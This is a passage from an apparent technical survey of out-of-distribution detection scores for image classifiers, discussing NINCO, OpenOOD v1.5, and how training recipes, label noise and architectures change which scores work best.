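| KNN | 77.50 | 84.25 | 62.57 | 62.71 |

On the full SSB-hard set, the AUROCs of the top six scores are within 1.3 points of one another. On the clean images they span nine points, and relative Mahalanobis moves from sixth place to first. The clean set has only 208 images, so each AUROC is uncertain by a few points, but sampling error is unlikely to explain a nine-point gap between scores computed on the same images. On Places, cleaning raises the AUROC of every score and barely changes their order.

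### NINCO

To avoid these problems, Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO by hand. They chose 64 varied, difficult classes that are absent from ImageNet-1K, taking more than half from Species and the rest from sources such as food photographs and nursing-home objects. They then inspected every image, with a ViT's top five predictions displayed beside it to help them remember the 1,000 ID classes. They removed images that were ambiguous, showed any part of an ID object, or lacked the OOD object itself, as in a photograph of animal tracks. That left 5,879 images. They also published 2,715 clean images from eleven older test sets.

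They tested eleven scores on 26 ImageNet classifiers and averaged FPR95 over the 64 classes, so that each class counts equally. The table summarizes their results by classifier:

| Score | Classifiers on which it beat MSP | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Relative Mahalanobis | 22 of 26 | 54.7 |
| Relative cosine | 23 | 55.9 |
| Cosine with class means | 23 | 57.0 |
| ViM | 17 | 59.2 |
| Maximum logit | 16 | 60.2 |
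| Mahalanobis | 15 | 61.2 |
| KL matching | 16 | 62.3 |
| MSP | – | 62.9 |
| ReAct | 14 | 64.7 |
| Energy | 11 | 64.7 |
| KNN | 10 | 65.8 |

The relative cosine applies a softmax to the cosines with the class means, so it measures how much closer the nearest mean is than the others. Only relative Mahalanobis and the two cosine scores beat MSP fairly consistently, and even they accept more than half of the OOD images on average.

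Mahalanobis gave the best single result, an FPR95 of 27.5% on a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K, compared with 51.9% for MSP. But it did worse than MSP on 11 of the other classifiers. The experiment clipped only the top 1% of activations for ReAct, which may have worsened its results. Clipping the top 10% worked much better on the ReAct paper's ResNet-50.

The ranking of the scores on the pretrained ViT also depended on the test set. On the older, contaminated sets, ViM came first and relative Mahalanobis sixth. On NINCO, Mahalanobis came first, relative Mahalanobis second and ViM third.

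### Fur seals and donuts

Because NINCO is divided into classes, it shows which OOD images a detector misses. The best detector, Mahalanobis on the pretrained ViT, accepted no California pitcher plants but almost every Galápagos fur seal:

| OOD class | FPR95 | ID class most often predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | 98% | sea lion |
| Cat-faced spider | 91% | barn spider |
| Donut | 84% | bagel |
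| Chicken quesadilla | 73% | burrito |
| Spaghetti bolognese | 69% | carbonara |

Few people could reliably tell the seal and the spider from their ID counterparts, but most can tell a donut from a bagel. The seal can still be detected. A ViT trained to classify all of ImageNet-21K, which has a class for fur seals, labelled 92% of the seal images correctly and only 6% as sea lions.

Some failures come from the score rather than the classifier. On a pretrained ConvNeXt, the Mahalanobis score classified 87.5% of the gramophone images as in-distribution (ID), while the energy, cosine and nearest-neighbour scores classified none of them as ID. The network's features distinguish gramophones from ID images, but the Mahalanobis distance makes poor use of them.

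A score can also have a better average without doing better on the hardest classes. On the pretrained ViT, the maximum logit's average FPR95 was 14 points lower than MSP's, but most of this gain came from classes that were already fairly easy. The two scores did about equally well on the hardest classes.

### The unit tests

NINCO comes with 17 unit tests of 400 synthetic images each. They include all-black and all-white frames, single colours, stripes, several kinds of noise, and ImageNet photographs with their pixels shuffled. Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest counting a test as failed if the detector accepts more than 10% of the test's images. They report the number of failures separately from the NINCO average because detecting black frames from a camera is a different problem from detecting an unfamiliar animal.

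Many detectors that do well on photographs fail these tests. ViM, Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis each failed several tests on at least 21 of the 26 classifiers. Each of the two cosine scores did so on only seven. The table gives FPR95 on four tests for the pretrained ViT and for a ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet-1K:

| Classifier and score | Black | White | Grey | Horizontal stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
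| ViT, MSP | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| ViT, ViM | 0.0 | 100.0 | 46.0 | 0.0 |
| ViT, Mahalanobis | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ViT, cosine | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ConvNeXt, MSP | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 60.5 |
| ConvNeXt, ViM | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| ConvNeXt, Mahalanobis | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 87.5 |
| ConvNeXt, cosine | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 27.5 |

All black frames are the same picture, so a detector accepts either all of them or none. The separate test for black matters because a detector can reject nearly all random colours and still accept every black frame, as ViM did on the pretrained ConvNeXt.

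Feature norms may explain much of the pattern. Müller and Hein later found that simple synthetic images tend to have short feature vectors (see the MaxCos section). A short vector can have a short residual and lie close to the class means, which raises its ViM and Mahalanobis scores. Length doesn't affect its MaxCos score, because the cosine depends only on direction.

### OpenOOD v1.5

Zhang and colleagues wanted to make results from different papers comparable. They reviewed more than 100 recent papers and found little agreement on which OOD sets to use with which training data. Some authors had also tuned their methods on the OOD images they later used for testing, which inflates their results.

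OpenOOD sets aside images for tuning. For ImageNet-1K, these are 5,000 of the 50,000 ID validation images and 1,763 images from OpenImage-O. The final test uses the settings with the best AUROC on these images and covers the remaining 45,000 ID images and the OOD sets. This rule is much stricter than earlier practice, but it favours settings that work on far-OOD images, because the OOD tuning images come from one of the far-OOD sets.

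OpenOOD's near group (SSB-hard and NINCO) and far group (iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O) leave out Places because it is contaminated. Zhang and colleagues also object to ImageNet-O because its image selection biases comparisons that involve a ResNet-50 or MSP.

These are the AUROC results for an ordinary ResNet-50:

| Score | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| ASH | 78.17 | 95.74 |
| ReAct | 77.38 | 93.67 |
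| Relative Mahalanobis | 76.99 | 86.38 |
| KL matching | 76.64 | 87.60 |
| Maximum logit | 76.46 | 89.57 |
| MSP | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| Energy | 75.89 | 89.47 |
| ODIN | 74.75 | 89.47 |
| DICE | 73.07 | 90.95 |
| GradNorm | 72.96 | 90.25 |
| ViM | 72.08 | 92.68 |
| KNN | 71.10 | 90.18 |
| GRAM | 61.70 | 79.71 |
| Mahalanobis | 55.44 | 74.25 |

Every score except GRAM and Mahalanobis beats MSP on far-OOD images, but only five do on near-OOD images. The difference is clearest for ViM, which has the third-best far-OOD result but scores four points below MSP on near-OOD images. Zhang and colleagues suggest that near-OOD detection has progressed more slowly partly because most earlier papers developed and tested their methods on far-OOD images.

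The ranking of the scores changes again on small images. For classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, KNN is the best post-hoc score on near-OOD images, at 90.64%. GradNorm reaches only 54.90%, little better than chance, and ASH falls to 75.27%. No score was best on every benchmark.

OpenOOD also has an online leaderboard, which ranks combinations of classifier and score by near-OOD AUROC. In the version printed in 2023, ASH ranked first with 82.16% on a ResNet-50 trained using AugMix, a way of altering training images. Relative Mahalanobis on a ViT ranked second with 80.09%, and ASH on the ordinary ResNet-50 ranked ninth.

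### GradNorm and MSP change places

The results for GradNorm and MSP show how much a conclusion can depend on the test set. The table gives AUROC for the same ResNet-50. The NINCO figures are calculated from the near-OOD averages and the SSB-hard results.

| Test set | MSP | GradNorm |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 88.41 | 93.89 |
| Places | 80.55 | 86.05 |
| Textures | 82.43 | 92.05 |
| SSB-hard, full | 72.09 | 71.90 |
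| SSB-hard, clean | 75.62 | 68.16 |
| NINCO | 79.95 | 74.02 |

GradNorm beats MSP by more than five points on each of the three sets that OpenOOD takes from the four-dataset suite. It also did clearly better in its original experiments on SUN, the fourth set, which OpenOOD leaves out. Someone who saw only the four-dataset suite would choose GradNorm, but MSP leads by six points on NINCO.

MSP appears tied on the full SSB-hard set but leads by more than seven points on the clean images, which is consistent with the NINCO results. Contamination seems to have hidden most of the difference.

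The reversal likely occurs because GradNorm multiplies its confidence measure by the L1 norm of the features. This helps if OOD images activate the network weakly, as many images of plants, scenes and textures may. On many networks, though, natural OOD images like those in NINCO have larger feature norms than ID images.

GradNorm again outperforms MSP when the ID images include corrupted and restyled pictures of known classes, with a near-OOD AUROC of 62.70% against 60.79%. Both results are poor, but a user who expects blurred or unusual ID images might reasonably prefer GradNorm.

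### Do these scores measure the right thing?

Li and colleagues argue that, even on a clean test set, no score computed from an ordinary classifier measures whether an image is OOD. Logit scores measure uncertainty about which known class is correct, and feature scores measure distance from the training features. Both often correlate with being OOD but are not equivalent to it.

A classifier can be uncertain about an image from a known class and confident about an OOD image. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several known classes, so uncertainty between labels is reasonable. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with a clean set of OOD images, logit scores had an AUROC of about 60%. Their example of confidence on OOD images is the "striped" class in Textures, on which all the logit scores did about as well as chance. This example is weaker than it looks, because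 some of the striped images show zebras, and a classifier should be confident about those.

They separate two sources of error in feature scores. In the first, the features of ID and OOD images overlap, as those of cats and dogs did in their small network. In the second, the features differ, but only in a few directions, and irrelevant variation in the rest hides the difference. To measure the second, they used both ID and OOD images to find a small set of useful directions and computed the Mahalanobis distance in those directions only. AUROC rose by more than ten points on average across four ImageNet classifiers. But the best directions for one OOD set made detection worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing which OOD images to expect.

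A one-dimensional example from the same paper shows that a better description of the ID data does not necessarily give a better detector. ID values come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD values from one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. Scoring each value x by its exact ID density gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Scoring it by −x, which treats smaller values as more likely to be ID, gives 92.1%, even though −x does not measure how common a value is in the ID data.

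The best reply comes from the same example. The score −x works only because the OOD values lie to the right. If their mean were −2, its AUROC would fall to 7.9%, while the density score would still have 85.5%. When we don't know what the OOD data will look like, it is reasonable to accept a score that is never the best but works in either case. Distance and doubt are substitutes of this kind, and only experiments can show how often they fail.

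Li and colleagues consider an "everything else" class the most natural alternative, but it also depends on guessing which OOD images will appear. They trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with a third class for everything else, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of that class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the third class, but it did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

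Their claim that much of the error is irreducible is also too strong. They treat the performance of a linear classifier trained on both ID and OOD features as an upper limit for every feature-based score. A nonlinear score, such as a nearest-neighbour distance, could in principle separate features that no linear classifier can. Even their estimated limit is sometimes high. For the largest model they tested, a ViT pretrained on internet-scale data, the linear classifier's AUROC was a little below 95% on a difficult OOD set.

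They also accept that pretraining on many classes usually helps, and the NINCO results support this. Mahalanobis on the pretrained ViT reached an average AUROC of 95.0%. Many NINCO classes also appear in ImageNet-21K, but Bitterwolf and colleagues found no clear difference in the benefit of pretraining between those classes and the rest. This suggests that the benefit doesn't come only from seeing the OOD classes during pretraining.

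The fur seal results show the limits of this reply. The ViT's pretraining included a class for fur seals, but Mahalanobis still classified 98% of the fur seal images as ID after the network had learned the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes.

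## How training and architecture change the ranking

Most of the experiments described so far used a few networks, most often a ResNet-50 trained with its original recipe. Someone who needs a classifier today may well download a more accurate version trained with a newer recipe. Krumpl and colleagues examined how much the recipe affects out-of-distribution detection by testing 56 ImageNet ResNet-50s, which share an architecture and a set of classes and differ only in how they were trained.

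### Fifty-six versions of one network

The table gives the range of ID accuracy and AUROC in each group of networks. Each AUROC is averaged over all 21 scores and eight test sets.

| Training | Networks | ID accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 1 | 76.19 | 89.07 |
| Adversarial training | 15 | 54.55–75.90 | 70.62–88.90 |
| Data augmentation | 22 | 60.22–78.62 | 79.65–89.72 |
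| Contrastive or self-supervised | 7 | 68.99–77.37 | 79.02–87.99 |
| Newer complete recipes | 10 | 77.45–80.92 | 74.33–86.74 |
| Frozen random filters | 1 | 74.87 | 79.83 |

Adversarial training uses images altered to fool the network. Data augmentation alters training images in other ways, such as by changing their colours or mixing them together. Contrastive and self-supervised methods learn features by comparing images, then add a final layer to predict the classes.

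Five of the test sets make up OpenOOD's near and far groups. The other three are handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing and NINCO's unit tests. Krumpl and colleagues retuned each score's settings for every network, so a score can't fail merely because its default settings suit the original training recipe.

A more accurate classifier does not always detect OOD images better, though researchers have often assumed it does. AUROC rose with accuracy up to the original network's 76.19%, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that accuracy, AUROC tended to fall slightly, with a correlation of −0.08.

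Accuracy explains little of either trend. Most of the inaccurate networks had adversarial training, which seems to harm detection regardless of accuracy. One such network has an accuracy of 62.86% and an average AUROC of 79.85%. A network trained only on stylized versions of ImageNet pictures is less accurate, at 60.22%, but has a higher AUROC of 84.65%.

Two recipes, A1 and A1h, both reach about 80.1% accuracy, but their AUROCs are 84.65% and 75.69%. The best network for detection was trained with AugMix, a form of data augmentation, and beat the original on both measures (77.63% accuracy and 89.72% AUROC). Accuracy can therefore improve without making detection worse, but all ten of the newer complete recipes were worse at detection than the original.

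### The match between network and score

Krumpl and colleagues used an analysis of variance to divide the variation in AUROC among its sources. The type of OOD image accounted for the largest share, 34.22%. The pairing of network and score was second, at 21.05%. This share reflects how much better or worse a score does on a particular network than the averages for that score and that network would predict. The choice of network alone accounted for 9.69% and the choice of score alone for only 7.08%.

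How much of the variation comes from the pairing of score and classifier depends on the test sets. Near-OOD images are hard for every combination, which hides some of the differences. Without those images, the pairing accounted for about a third of the variation.

The effect of a training loss can depend on the score it is paired with. The network trained with a supervised contrastive loss has an average AUROC of 79.02%, ten points below the original network's. Yet in the nearest-neighbour paper's ImageNet experiments, a contrastive loss greatly improved the nearest-neighbour score.

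SCALE had the best average rank over the 56 networks, at 5.15 out of 21, followed by GRAM at 6.54. Their 95% confidence intervals overlap (4.08 to 6.22 and 5.84 to 7.24), so SCALE's lead is uncertain. SCALE's results also varied widely between networks, while GRAM and fDBD were steadier, with average AUROCs only 1.74 and 2.17 points below their results on the original network.

ReAct, ASH, SCALE, DICE and GradNorm did best, or nearly best, with the original training recipe. Krumpl and colleagues suspect that these methods are too specialized, because their designers developed and tested them on networks of this kind. Readers who see only the usual ResNet-50 tables will therefore tend to overestimate these methods.

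GRAM's second place is surprising, since it was near the bottom of OpenOOD's own ResNet-50 table. Krumpl and colleagues used a different implementation, which follows the original method in using intermediate layers, and this may partly explain the result. Their choice of test images may also have helped GRAM. They suggest that early layers retain information about digits and synthetic patterns that the last features may lose, so GRAM might rank lower on photographs alone.

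Some of the largest differences between networks also occurred on the supposedly easy images. A score that reliably detects unfamiliar animals can become unreliable on handwritten digits when the training recipe changes.

### What mixed images do to the features

Two augmentations, MixUp and CutMix, were especially harmful. MixUp blends two training images, say 60% of a dog and 40% of a car, and combines their labels in the same proportions. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and weights the two labels by area. The TorchVision 2 recipe uses both, along with label smoothing, which moves a little of each label's probability to the other classes.

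With an ordinary label, the training loss keeps falling as the correct class's logit grows relative to the others, so training favors ever larger logits. With a mixed label of 60% dog and 40% car, the loss is lowest when the two logits differ by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, and a larger gap increases it. Label smoothing also limits the gap, but less strongly. With 1,000 classes and 10% smoothing, the loss is lowest at a gap of log(0.9001/0.0001) = 9.1. The network can keep its logits small by keeping its features small.

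The measurements by Krumpl and colleagues fit this explanation. The last two rows of the table give FPR95 with iNaturalist plants as the OOD images:

| | Original | MixUp | CutMix | TorchVision 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | 76.19 | 77.55 | 78.62 | 80.92 |
| Average L2 feature norm (original = 1) | 1 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Total feature variance (original = 1) | 1 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
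| FPR95, maximum logit | 30.62 | 57.70 | 70.93 | 77.52 |
| FPR95, ReAct | 16.75 | 40.46 | 58.51 | 88.55 |

Accuracy rises from left to right while both detectors get worse. The maximum logits span a narrower range, and those of ID and OOD images overlap more. ReAct has about half the error of the maximum logit at the far left but a higher error than the maximum logit at the far right.

ReAct relies on an activation pattern that changes under the newer training recipes. Activations close to zero are about 100 times as common on TorchVision 2 as on the original network. If a few large activations provide most of the evidence for a class, clipping them removes that evidence, as a cap of 2 did for input A.

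Sparse features can also disable SCALE. If SCALE uses the top 10% of activations and fewer than 10% of each image's activations are above zero, the top 10% account for the whole sum, so the ratio r is 1 for every image. SCALE then multiplies every image's features by the same factor, 2.72, and can no longer favour ID images.

The newer features have smaller length and variance, which fits Krumpl and colleagues' description of them as increasingly compressed, but they do not consistently use fewer directions. By the measure in the same experiment, the number of directions was about a quarter lower than the original's with MixUp and twice as high with TorchVision 2.

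Nearest neighbours, relative Mahalanobis and GRAM held up better under these recipes. The nearest-neighbour score scales every feature vector to length 1, so it isn't affected when the features shrink overall.

### Images the classifier gets wrong

A classifier's mistakes on known classes can look like OOD images to a detector. To measure this, Krumpl and colleagues computed AUROC separately for correctly and incorrectly classified ID images:

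| Score | Correct ID against OOD | Incorrect ID against OOD | Correct against incorrect ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.72 | 67.70 | 84.75 |
| Nearest neighbours | 89.13 | 83.96 | 63.15 |
| GRAM | 89.67 | 89.66 | 50.03 |

MSP does slightly better than the other two methods when the classifier is right and much worse when it is wrong. GRAM is unaffected by the classifier's mistakes, so it can't be used to find them. MSP's low figure on misclassified ID images is a weakness only if the system should accept those images. If a person will check every rejected image, rejecting mistakes as well may be useful.

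The split helps explain why MSP improves so steeply with accuracy. A detector's overall AUROC is the average of its AUROCs on correctly and incorrectly classified ID images, weighted by their shares. If accuracy fell from 76.19% to 54.55%, the lowest in the study, and nothing else changed, MSP would lose 0.216 × (90.72 − 67.70) = 5.0 points, while nearest neighbours would lose only 1.1. Part of the apparent link between accuracy and detection therefore comes from the changing mix of ID images.

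Across all the scores, the gap between correctly classified and misclassified images was about ten points, but networks trained with MixUp or CutMix showed almost no gap for any score. On the original network, every score still did clearly better than chance on misclassified images, so these scores do more than detect mistakes.

### Wrong labels in the training data

Wrong training labels also lower accuracy, and they are common when people label images quickly or a program collects labels from the web. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund studied their effect in *A noisy elephant in the room* (2024) by training 396 small classifiers (ResNet-18s, MLP-Mixers and compact transformers) on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or a collection of clothing photographs. The labels were either clean or contained real or artificial mistakes.

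With only 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, median AUROC over all networks and scores fell by more than five points. The table shows the best AUROC that several scores reached on any CIFAR-10 network, with real labelling mistakes:

| Score | Clean labels | 9% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 94.45 | 89.49 | 88.60 |
| Mahalanobis | 96.07 | 87.93 | 86.74 |
| ViM | 95.65 | 89.90 | 86.31 |
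| Nearest neighbours | 93.63 | 90.07 | 86.30 |
| Energy | 91.31 | 84.87 | 83.04 |
| MSP | 91.34 | 85.19 | 82.48 |

The scores that compare features with training data still outperform energy and MSP by about three to six points. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggest that these scores depend more on what the ID images look like and less on the classifier's prediction. MSP's median AUROC for separating misclassified ID images from OOD images was about 50%, regardless of the classifier's accuracy.

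At the same error rate, random labeling mistakes harmed detection more than human ones, although classification accuracy was similar. Human mistakes concentrate on confusing images, which may allow a network to stay confident about the rest. Random mistakes have no such pattern for the network to learn, so its confidence falls on all ID images.

Mahalanobis needs labels to compute its class means. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues got better results using the full training set, including its mislabeled images, than using a smaller validation set with clean labels. In their experiments, having more images mattered more than having correct labels.

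GRAM was the most robust score in the table, but its steadiness over the 56 ResNet-50s doesn't guarantee that it will work on other kinds of network. It worked best on ResNet-18 and often did worse than chance on the Mixers and compact transformers.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Many vision transformers first learn from a larger dataset and then adapt to the 1,000 ImageNet classes through fine-tuning. Müller and Hein varied both stages in a study of 296 vision transformers: 222 trained first on ImageNet-21k or only on ImageNet-1K, and 74 based on CLIP. The OOD images came from NINCO and its unit tests.

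Pretraining largely determined which kind of score worked. After CLIP pretraining, Mahalanobis failed even on networks as accurate as those where it worked (see the section on distances). Other feature scores, such as ViM, also failed to beat logit scores on the CLIP networks, where the maximum logit worked best. Müller and Hein suggest that CLIP's training, based on cosine similarity, organizes the features in a way that doesn't suit feature scores.

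The fine-tuning learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights, had an effect almost as large. The table shows how Mahalanobis performed on 27 ViT-B/16 networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, each fine-tuned at two learning rates. Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, was either 0.1 or 0.03 during pretraining.

| Weight decay | Fine-tuning rate | Networks | FPR95 on NINCO | FPR95 on unit tests |
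|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 14 | 28.5–41.9 | 0.0–1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 14 | 30.9–47.2 | 27.5–83.1 |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 13 | 29.6–51.1 | 0.0–57.0 |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 13 | 31.6–52.3 | 32.1–77.7 |

The higher learning rate made results on NINCO only slightly worse, but it made detection of the synthetic images much worse in every case. This damage does not show up in accuracy. One pretrained network had an accuracy of 84.5% at the lower rate and 83.9% at the higher one, while its FPR95 on the synthetic unit tests rose from 0.0% to 48.1%.

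The maximum logit passed almost all the unit tests on these networks, and its best results on NINCO mostly came with the higher learning rate and the lower weight decay. For one network with the lower weight decay, raising the learning rate reduced the maximum logit's FPR95 on NINCO from 49.7% to 43.5%. The best way to fine-tune a transformer for OOD detection therefore depends on the score.

Müller and Hein suggest that strong weight decay gives the features a useful structure during pretraining and that fine-tuning at a low learning rate preserves it. One of their experiments makes this doubtful for the unit-test images, on which the networks with strong weight decay had an FPR95 between 46.3% and 92.5% before fine-tuning. Whatever allows Mahalanobis to reject these images seems to appear during fine-tuning at the low rate.

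Unlike with the ResNet-50s, the settings that improved accuracy in ViT-B/16 networks trained only on ImageNet-1K usually also improved the maximum logit's results on NINCO, with a rank correlation of 0.88. Stronger augmentation improved both accuracy and detection. Whether newer training harms detection therefore depends on the recipe and the network.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

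Krumpl and colleagues also tested four ViT-B/16 networks trained only on ImageNet-1K. These were more accurate than many of the ResNet-50s but no better at detection. Nearest neighbours, relative Mahalanobis and GRAM remained fairly reliable, while methods that alter the activations got much worse, partly because transformers can have negative activations.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared scores on smaller images and found different winners. They trained VGG-13 convolutional networks from scratch and fine-tuned a pretrained ViT on CIFAR-10, two versions of CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. They ranked the scores within each combination of dataset and training method, then used statistical tests to find which were tied for the lead. They excluded misclassified ID images from the OOD comparisons, so detecting mistakes didn't improve a score's rank. They defined the near, mid and far groups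 by distances between datasets in CLIP's feature space.

| Task | Leading scores on VGG-13 | Leading scores on ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on ID images | GEN, MSP | GEN, MSP |
| Near-OOD | Energy, maximum logit, NNGuide | GradNorm, kernel PCA |
| Mid- and far-OOD | NNGuide, fDBD, largest cosine | GradNorm, kernel PCA |

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute the difference to neural collapse, which also makes the class means point in the same directions as the weight vectors. Their TinyImageNet convolutional networks were close to this state. The features of an ID image then lie almost exactly along one class direction, while those of an OOD image are likely to fall between directions, so the largest cosine separates ID from OOD images well. On CIFAR-100, the weights and class means matched less closely, and fDBD, which measures the distance to the actual decision boundaries, was also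 among the best scores.

The fine-tuned ViT was further from neural collapse. Its class means were a poorer summary of how it classified images, which may explain why the cosine score lost its advantage. GradNorm improved as the number of classes grew, and kernel PCA was stronger with few classes.

This comparison can't show that architecture causes the difference, because the ViT was pretrained and the convolutional networks weren't. It also used small datasets, so GradNorm's success may not carry over to ImageNet. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier conclude that the learned features matter more than the score's sophistication. In the ResNet-50 results, the match between features and score mattered more than either alone, which suggests a slightly different conclusion.

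*Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (Han, He and colleagues, 2025) provides a further test, in a very different field, of which scores depend most on the network. The ID classes were 54 kinds of plankton and related sea life. The near-OOD set contained 26 other kinds, and the far-OOD set contained bubbles, particles and ordinary photographs. The study trained nine networks, including ResNets, DenseNets and a ViT, from scratch on the ID classes.

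The scores that depended most on the network were GradNorm, ReAct, ASH and SHE, which multiplies an image's features by the average features of the predicted class. Those that depended least were nearest neighbours, fDBD, ViM and Relation, which is based on similarities between images. This largely agrees with the ResNet-50 study, even though that study varied the training instead of the architecture.

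ViM had the best overall results, with an AUROC of 96.26% on near-OOD plankton and 97.57% on bubbles and particles. It performed consistently across these networks, but it doesn't do well on every dataset. On OpenOOD's near-OOD images, it was four points worse than MSP with an ordinary ResNet-50. GradNorm did better on the ViT than on the other networks, as in the comparison by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, but its near-OOD AUROC on the ViT was only 81.05%.

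The main tables in the plankton benchmark report each score's results on whichever of nine networks suited it best. This favours scores whose performance varies a lot between networks, such as ReAct and ASH. A user with one fixed classifier should expect worse results from these two than the tables show.

Han and colleagues also found that more accurate networks detected unfamiliar plankton better, with a rank correlation of 0.67. For ordinary photographs, the correlation was 0.25 and not statistically significant. The evidence for a general link is weak because the comparison covered only four architectures. One of them, the ViT, was about five points less accurate than the rest and could account for much of the trend.

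Single scores can fail badly on particular networks, so *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines energy with measures of how close a prediction is to changing and how stable it is when the image is flipped or cropped. On standard ImageNet tests, the combination kept an average AUROC of at least 80% on four networks, while ASH fell to 52.38% on a ViT and DICE to 54.46% on a Swin transformer. However, seven of the 15 single scores had a better overall average.
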